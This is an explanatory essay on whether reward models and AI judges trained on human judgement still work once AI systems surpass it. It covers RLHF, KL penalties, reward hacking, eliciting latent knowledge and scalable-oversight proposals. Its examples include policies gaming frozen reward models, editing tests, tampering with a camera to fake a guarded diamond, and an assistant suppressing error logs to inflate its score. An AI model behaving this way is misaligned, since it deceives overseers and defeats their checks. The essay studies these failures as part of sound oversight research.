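# Whether evaluators trained on human judgement still work on AI systems that surpass it

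## How learned evaluators train AI systems and where human judgement runs out

Reinforcement learning gives an AI system a numerical reward for its behaviour and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In Go or chess, the rules of the game determine the reward. No such rules exist for most of the work people want from AI, such as summarising a long document fairly or writing a program that other people can maintain. For these tasks, developers get the reward from a learned evaluator, a model trained on examples of how people judge the task or carry it out.

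An evaluator is anything that scores a system's behaviour during training or testing. A reward model is an evaluator fitted to human comparisons or demonstrations, and its score serves as the training signal. A judge is a person, or a language model with suitable instructions, that reads an output and gives a verdict on it. The policy is the model being trained.

Training an AI system with a reward model depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. The reward model can apply their judgement millions of times, but it is far from clear that it will be right about cases they would have got wrong. Once the system improves past what people can check, the reward model still scores its work, and the scores may keep rising whether or not the work is getting better.

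### Why people train evaluators

Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that writing text fits the standard form of a reinforcement-learning problem well. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the result is the text with that token added. The only missing part is the reward, which has to come from data.

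Hand-written rewards tend to fail when a system optimizes them strongly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision. If it earns reward for using bleach, which normally rises with the amount of cleaning done, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the evaluator's score without doing the intended task better.

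One way round the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. They suggested preferring rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks like driving, where an expert can show the right balance between competing aims more easily than write it down. Their method assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and looks for behaviour that scores as well as the expert's.

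The approach is still in use. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model judge to tell reference answers from a policy's own answers, and rewarded the policy according to the probability the judge gave to its answer being a reference. With a capable enough judge and enough training, this worked as well as training with an exact correctness check on four-digit multiplication, small coding puzzles and chemical formulae. But the method needs reference answers, and there are none to collect for a task that nobody can do.

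Comparing behaviours is easier for people than demonstrating them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train behaviours that a person can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of clips, each clip one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The paper also found that people gave more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them one at a time.

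### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, the probability is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, as Christiano and colleagues note. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

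Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to assign high probability to the choices people made. For this pair, the model gives A a 0.69 probability of being chosen, so the penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if they chose B. In the second case, the fit pulls the two scores closer together or reverses them.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same 0.69, so a high score alone shows only that people are likely to prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is good. The formula also has no term for truth. If people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one in 69 comparisons out of 100, the best fit puts the wrong answer 0.8 ahead. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any given rater response was random, but this does not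 correct a mistake that most raters share.

### The training loop

With language models, the usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Collect judgements. A language model that has already learned from good examples writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one.
2. Fit the evaluator. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes. They then fit the scores to the comparisons.
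3. Train the policy. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. Go round again. The improved policy writes the next pairs for people to compare. It can also help people judge them, for example by pointing out errors, or take over as the judge.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the comparisons or scores the policy's answers directly. A verifiable reward comes from a program that compares an answer with a known solution, runs unit tests on code, or passes a proof to a proof checker.

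In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to verifiable rewards. They add that automatic scoring still requires people if every new task needs its own answer key or tests. Their survey orders training methods from L0, where a person supplies a judgement or an answer for every case, to L4, where the policy, rewards and tasks develop together while people set aims and safety limits and carry out independent checks. RLHF covers the first two levels because it turns individual comparisons (L0) into a reusable evaluator (L1). Policies can also exploit mechanical checks. In one coding task, Bou and colleagues left the test file editable, which let them detect a policy that earned its reward by changing the test.

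Training hard against a learned score is risky, and developers usually restrain it with a KL penalty. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes the penalty as a deduction from the score:

reward = score − β × (ln p − ln q)

Here p is the probability of the answer under the current policy, q is its probability under the model that training started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 2.0 and training has made it eight times as likely. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.21 and the reward is about 1.79. With β at 1 the penalty is about 2.08, slightly more than the whole score.

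*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the policy's answers close to the kind the evaluator learned from. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model. If that model often gave a wrong answer that raters liked, the policy can keep giving it with almost no penalty.

A simpler way to use an evaluator is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model, but raising n still puts more pressure on the evaluator, because a larger pool contains more unusual answers and only the top score counts. With either method, overoptimisation can occur, which means pushing the score past the point where a higher score means better work.

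### From costly judgement to missing judgement

Amodei and colleagues set out "scalable oversight" as a research problem in 2016, but they focused mostly on the limited time people have to evaluate an AI system's work. A user could grade an office-cleaning robot properly by inspecting the office for a few hours. No one has time to do that for every training example, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A year later, Christiano and colleagues made real progress on this time problem. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a reward model scored the rest.

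*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) addressed work that people cannot evaluate unaided, such as machine code, a large corporate network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. It proposed that each generation of trained systems help people evaluate the next. For instance, a person grading a novel written by an AI system could have assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The term "scalable oversight" now covers various methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise more capable systems. One of these is debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge.

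The 2018 proposal depends on evaluation being easier than production for many of the tasks that matter. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, but argued that evaluation becomes easier than production again if the system must also explain its answer. They left open whether small errors by one generation of assistants grow into larger errors in the next.

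### Three ways an evaluator can fall behind

As systems improve, three things change at once, and they call for different remedies.

The tasks may become too hard for the judges. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes this as a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer people can't determine, such as whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. In July 2024, Leike thought people could usually still tell whether a chatbot's response was good. Two years later, Yang and colleagues discussed tasks near or above expert difficulty, where evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. Collecting more labels from the same people helps little here if they keep making the same mistakes.

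An evaluator may also have to judge subjects it wasn't trained on, which is a form of distribution shift. For example, a reward model fitted to everyday questions might have to score legal drafting or chemistry. This can happen even with work that a qualified person would find easy to judge, in which case new labels on that subject may fix the problem. But the failure is hard to notice, because models facing unfamiliar inputs often make mistakes with high confidence, as Amodei and colleagues warned. Leike and colleagues consider the problem more serious in the reward model than in the policy, since developers can sometimes retrain a damaged policy if the reward model is still sound.

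Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those the evaluator overrates. If an evaluator badly overrates one answer in a hundred, the chance that 100 independent answers include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Best-of-100 selection keeps the highest-scoring answer, so it will pick an overrated one if the error lifts its score above the rest. An evaluator can therefore look accurate on a random sample and still be a poor guide for training.

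An Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce shows the effect in training. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The game score made the failure obvious, but without one it can be hard to tell a loophole from a brilliant solution. Marking down everything strange would also mark down good solutions, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which Leike and colleagues cite. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

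### Experiments that separate the three

Since all three changes tend to arrive together in practice, researchers try to vary one at a time:

| What changes | What the experimenter does | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty | Gives judges harder questions with known answers, or trains a strong model on a weak model's labels | The subject; no policy trains against the judge |
| Subject | Fits an evaluator on one subject and tests it on another of similar difficulty | The difficulty; no policy trains against the evaluator |
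| Search | Trains or selects against a frozen evaluator with increasing force | The questions and the evaluator |

In these experiments, the experimenter has the ground truth, or a stand-in for it, and withholds it from the evaluator. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can grade afterwards. Studies of search often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and train a smaller reward model to imitate it. Leike points out that sandwiching will eventually stop working, because there will be nobody left to hire who can give better labels. Tests based on outcomes, such as running a piece of code, are also limited, because carrying out an agent's plan to find out whether it hurts people could hurt them.

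The effects of difficulty, distribution shift and search can never be separated perfectly. Harder questions often look different from easier ones, so a test of difficulty can also pick up some distribution shift. Training against a frozen evaluator also causes distribution shift, because the policy's behaviour drifts away from the examples on which the evaluator learned. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The researchers attributed this to the changing distribution of the agent's behaviour, but maximising a partly wrong reward also contributed. Best-of-n sampling comes closer to isolating the effect of search, because the original model generates every candidate.

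Weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels, has its own measure. In the design that Leike describes, a small model learns a task from half of the training data and then labels the other half. A larger model, the student, learns from those labels. Training the larger model on correct labels gives the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from the weak model to the ceiling that the student covers:

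PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the weak model and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it did worse. PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. Scores of 78, 79.2 and 80 also give 0.6, although a difference of 1.2 points could easily be noise. Because the ceiling requires correct labels, researchers can't calculate PGR on the tasks that prompted the research. The experiments have to use tasks with known answers and small models in place of people. Leike acknowledges that people differ from small models, so the inference from one to the other is only an analogy.

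## Why human judgements may not settle cases nobody can check

In theory, a reward model may fail on work that nobody can check, even if it learns from unlimited data, for two reasons. First, judgements on easy cases fit many rules for scoring hard ones, so the data may not determine which rule the reward model learns. Second, a reward model that is nearly always right still makes some errors, which a policy can find if it searches hard enough for high scores.

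### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The all-zero reward that Ng and Russell pointed out is an extreme case. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analysed how much ambiguity remains in ordinary cases, and whether it does any harm, for several kinds of data. They put two reward functions in the same group if both would produce exactly the same data. More data of that kind can't distinguish the members of a group, but this doesn't matter if they all lead to the same policy.

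With demonstrations, the ambiguity is often harmless. If an expert takes every optimal action and no others, every reward function that fits the demonstrations has the same optimal actions in that environment, so a policy trained on any of them can match the expert.

Comparisons can reveal more than the order of the options because people are inconsistent. If raters choose A over B 69% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the size of the gap between A and B. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order, which isn't enough to choose between actions with uncertain results. For example, if three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3, a coin toss between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than the middle outcome. If they are worth 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same, but the middle outcome is worth more than the coin toss.

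The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure gives the action an average of 1, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 2 for failure. Demonstrations can't tell these two rewards apart. In a new environment where the action always succeeds, one reward values it at 2 and the other at 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: wherever the new environment works differently, a reward that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can take any value at all. (The proof relies on rewards that depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself.)

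Comparing all possible stretches of behaviour avoids this problem, but still gives no information about events that could not happen in the training environment. If a new environment leads to very different situations, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some fits to the data over others. Work beyond human ability raises a similar difficulty, because there are no reliable judgements to determine the reward.

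### Separating what people want from what they get wrong

These results assume that the learner knows how behaviour relates to goals, for instance that people choose well apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The paper shows that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

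A driver who misses the exit for home may have wanted to get home and lost concentration. But the same behaviour fits a driver who wanted to miss the exit and planned perfectly, or one who wanted nothing and would have driven that way regardless. Watching the driver on more roads doesn't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit the new behaviour. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, which a learner can partly resolve by observing an optimal expert in many environments.

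Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, and the silly explanations contain hardly any more. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument needs a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language to favour any answer.

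Learning what people want requires assumptions about which of their actions are mistakes, and those assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone. People seem to share many of them, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A developer could therefore build some of them in, but would then depend on having chosen the right ones.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, reaches a similar conclusion in the essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that we have a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. Even then, he writes, a perfectly accurate model of the person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a system must also know which parts of the person's behaviour to leave out.

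Developers normally improve a reward model by making it more accurate, but a more accurate model of raters also copies their mistakes more closely. Learning from judgements rather than demonstrations postpones this problem until the judges themselves make mistakes. Christiano thinks simple models of human error work well enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but probably won't work for designing a city or running a company.

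### Two reporters that agree on every checkable case

Perhaps the AI system itself could tell people what they are missing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, examines this idea. In its example, an AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show for a proposed series of actions, and the system looks for actions whose predicted video people would like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

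To predict that video correctly, the model must in some sense contain the information that the camera will show a false picture. So the researchers propose to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple cases, where people can supply the right answers, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

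Two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the direct translator, translates what the model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, uses the predicted video to predict what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond in place | Safe | Safe |
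| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could spot | Diamond in place | Stolen | Safe |

Only the first two cases can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and the reporters give the same answers in both. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies them.

Christiano and colleagues try several ways of favouring the direct translator. One is to have people devise plans that would fool other people, then label the results themselves. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who knows every trick a person could think of. Giving people AI assistants extends their understanding, but the prediction model may still learn things from its training that the assistants can't explain to anyone without using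 far more resources.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary has to grow as the prediction model becomes larger and stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the penalty starts to favour the human simulator. The report considers a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the prediction model has already done, but it could not show that this penalty would always be enough.

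This argument is about whether a method is guaranteed to work. The researchers reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they worry that methods suited to human-level systems could fail with little warning soon after systems pass that level. They think it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce an honest reporter. The example doesn't show how likely that is, but it explains why good results on checkable cases can't establish whether the reporter is honest.

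### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a related problem mathematically. In the model, the policy has access to everything relevant, while the evaluator sees only some observations and forms a belief about what happened. The evaluator's comparisons reflect how good the behaviour seems given that belief. If each state of the world always produces the same observation, standard RLHF trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

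In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failed attempt.

Suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure will value silence at −0.6. Hiding a failure then raises the assistant's score from −5 to −0.6, although the true result is worse. If the person put the chance at 90%, silence would score −5.4, so hiding the error would lower the score. Lang and colleagues trained policies on their own version of this example, and the policies switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where the theory predicted.

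They call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than a reference policy would, and gets a higher apparent score. The definition doesn't require intent. The opposite fault is "overjustification", in which a policy gives up too much to correct the evaluator's underestimates. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, and a suspicious evaluator assumes that the assistant did nothing. The assistant therefore learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read. Making evaluators more sceptical may just replace one problem with the other.

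Their main theorem is that a policy that looks as good as possible to the evaluator, but is not truly the best, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that looks worse.

One possible remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. If a person praises a robot hand because it seems to have grasped a ball, a developer who knows the person was mistaken can reward actual grasping instead of what the hand did. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a version that modelled those beliefs found it in three, one of which the researchers attributed to luck.

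Even if we know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly, the reward may remain ambiguous. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the person's feedback determines only an average value for the two cases. A reward that gives an enormous value to success with errors suppressed can fit that feedback as well as the true reward does, and it would again encourage the assistant to hide errors. When the reward is not ambiguous, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the reward.

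Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the approach to people who can see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who has every line of an attempted proof but can't tell whether it is correct. Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "this proof is correct", and show that feedback determines the true reward if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

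Nobody can write down all of a person's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a large pretrained model. This would work if some linear translation between the model's internal features and the person's matched what the person believes about each observation. Nobody would have to write the translation out. The idea is attractive but still theoretical, and it needs a model that accurately represents both people's true beliefs and their false ones.

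### Which imperfect rewards are safe to maximise

Suppose the evaluator has learned a reward quite close to the true one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when maximising such a substitute, or proxy, is safe. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in value can also matter. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy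 is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone, worth 3.

These safe proxies exist because the robot has only a few policies available. If the robot can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally, which are useless.

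The reason is easiest to see when a policy can toss a coin at the start. Suppose a proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst policy. Under each reward, any third policy is then as good as some random mixture of the two. If a third policy is level with a mixture that uses the best policy 40% of the time under the true reward, but 60% of the time under the proxy, then the true reward ranks it below a 50% mixture and the proxy ranks it above. The two rewards can avoid such disagreements only by giving the same percentage for every policy. The theorem also covers policies that choose separately at each step, and it still holds when restricted to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

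Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is very strict. A proxy fails it by ranking a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever find them. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it does not estimate how much harm an imperfect evaluator would do.

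### One bad output in a thousand

A low average error may not offer much protection, because the average weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the data, and training can change that frequency.

Suppose an evaluator is right about 999 of every 1,000 outputs that a model writes. The remaining one is wrong, and the evaluator gives it a higher score than any correct output. Best-of-n selection then picks a wrong output with probability 1 − 0.999^n:

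| Candidates (n) | Chance of selecting a wrong output |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The evaluator is 99.9% accurate throughout. A random test of 1,000 outputs would have a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a test would need about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Even a test that large might not help on work that people can't check, because the person marking the test could make the same mistake as the evaluator.

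A KL penalty limits the damage only if it is strong enough. The ideal policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose all the wrong outputs have the same score, and all the others score 1 point lower. With β at 1, the wrong outputs rise from 0.1% of the total to about 0.3%. With β at 0.2 they make up about 13%, and with β at 0.1 about 96%. A developer who can't recognise the wrong outputs would see the average score rise and have no obvious reason to strengthen the penalty.

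The example assumes that the wrong outputs always get the top score. More search would do much less harm if the evaluator made its mistakes at random and never rated a wrong output above the best correct ones.

### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a more extreme version of the problem, in which the evaluator can overrate an output by any amount. It models the evaluator's score as the true quality plus an error, and examines how often very large errors occur. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

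Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t², and a policy raises it to 1/t. Scores above t average 2t, so this adds about 2 to the average score. When t is 100, the policy gets such a score once in 100 outputs instead of once in 10,000, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.036. When t is 10,000, the gain is still about 2, but the divergence is only about 0.0008. The policy can therefore get the same gain for almost no penalty by relying on rarer, larger scores. If those scores are due to errors, the true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. They name this after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

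This doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of a score above t is e^−t, the same change produces a divergence of about 0.94 at t = 100 and almost exactly 1 at t = 10,000. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true quality rise without limit. They find a similar difference between heavy and light tails when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, which is close to best-of-n selection. Raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality back to where it started if errors are heavy-tailed, but keeps improving it if the tails are light enough.

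They also looked at two real reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so unlikely under the starting model that using the best of them in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against the worst case for those models.

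The favourable theorem is less reassuring about harder work because it requires the error to be independent of the true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate this. If people misjudge advanced work more often than simple work, the errors will depend on the quality that training is meant to improve. A limit on the score would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but the example with one bad output in a thousand has such a limit, and its final policy is still nearly always wrong.

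However, the policies in the heavy-tailed theorem are only some of those that score highly. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move away from the starting model, and true quality might then rise too. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a set value.

### How far the worst case applies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the strict definition of hackability counts almost every useful reward as unsafe. They start instead from the fact that designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal in ordinary behaviour. In traffic, for example, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. But in their traffic simulator, a policy that maximises average speed makes self-driving cars block the slip roads, so that motorway traffic flows freely while other cars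 wait indefinitely.

On their definition, reward hacking happens when a policy trained on such a proxy does worse, by the true reward, than the ordinary behaviour it started from. They then prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the behaviour has moved. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and D is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If D is 4 instead, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward could be lower than under the starting policy.

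Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare behaviour common. A policy that produced only the one-in-a-thousand outputs would have a KL divergence of about 6.9 from the starting model, but a chi-squared divergence of 999. With r at 0.8, the formula would guarantee a true improvement only if that policy's proxy gain exceeded about 19 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising chi-squared divergence, which generally worked as well as a KL penalty or better in their tests.

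*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and includes a proof that a policy maximising the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

These results answer the claim that every imperfect reward is dangerous, but they are harder to apply to work beyond human ability. Calculating r requires the true reward, which may be impossible to measure on tasks that people can't check. The formula also gives its best guarantees close to the starting policy. That is reassuring if the starting policy can already do the task well, but less so if training has to change it substantially.

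Another reply to the underdetermination argument is that training doesn't pick at random among the reward functions that fit the data. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal about proofs, programs and the physical world, and it may be easier for an evaluator to use what the model represents about correctness than to learn a detailed imitation of human error. A modest number of human labels might then be enough to train it to do so. The identifiability theorems are compatible with this, because they describe what the data alone can establish, not which reward function a particular learning method will choose.

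But pretraining could also favour the wrong fit. Models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human beliefs, including false ones, so it may be just as easy for a pretrained model to predict what a reader would think as what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worried that a language model's answers might merely predict what a person would say instead of expressing what the model has worked out. Theory can identify conditions under which a model would avoid repeating its teacher's mistakes, but testing whether a real model does so requires cases where the labels are wrong and the experimenter knows the right answer.

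## When a weak judge could be enough, in theory

A judge can supervise a task without being able to do it. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid, and a poor Go player can still count the score. Several proposals try to extend this to much harder work, either by dividing a judgement into parts that people can manage or by having AI systems show people where to look. There is also separate theoretical work on whether a strong student might learn from a teacher without copying its mistakes.

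### When checking is easier than producing

Leike and colleagues support their assumption that evaluation is easier than production with an analogy from complexity theory. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a given map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such a trip, but anyone can check a proposed one by following it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and if so, some answers are harder to find than to check.

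This supports the assumption less than it may seem to. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy doesn't show how many real tasks are like that. Even in the example, a round trip proves that the answer is "yes", but there may be no short proof of a "no". Sometimes producing a solution is easier than checking it. It is easy to write a computer program that stops, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A judge could encourage simpler programs by rejecting those that are too hard to understand, but this works only if good solutions can also be simple.

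In practice, the judge also has to know what to check. An investment plan might meet every requirement on a list and still be terrible because the list leaves out a risk. Noticing the missing risk may take as much understanding as writing a good plan.

### Using one system to judge the next

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which each generation of AI systems helps people judge the next. It starts with a task that people can judge unaided and moves on to progressively harder ones. In one of their examples, an AI system runs experiments and writes a research paper. AI assistants could review whether the experiments were sound, the result was new and the paper described it accurately. Each assistant's task has to be narrower than the task it helps to judge. Together, the assistants must also cover everything that matters, because training can push any aspect that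 nobody checks in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions.

Whether errors build up depends on how much of each generation's error reaches the next. If each generation adds a new error of 1% and inherits half of the previous generation's error, the total never exceeds 2%. If it inherits 1.5 times the previous generation's error instead, the total is about 13% by the fifth generation and 49% by the eighth. Nobody knows which case real systems are closer to.

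In a closely related method, iterated amplification, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) build a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones, without any external reward (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version. A person answers a question with a model's help, the model learns to imitate their joint answers, and the person works with the improved model in the next round.

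In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes described this as a growing tree. The first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The second imitates a person who can hand parts of a problem to the first model, and each later model adds another level. If every question splits into five, the seventh model imitates a tree with 5^6, or 15,625, small questions at the bottom, although nobody had to divide more than one question at a time.

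The method therefore depends on hard questions splitting into parts that people can answer and recombine. This seems plausible for an audit, but less so for a skill that nobody can explain, such as recognising a good melody. The 2018 experiments were in algorithmic environments, where problems are presumably easier to divide than in most human work.

### Debate over one disputed step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two debaters answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards each debater for winning. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a lie. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

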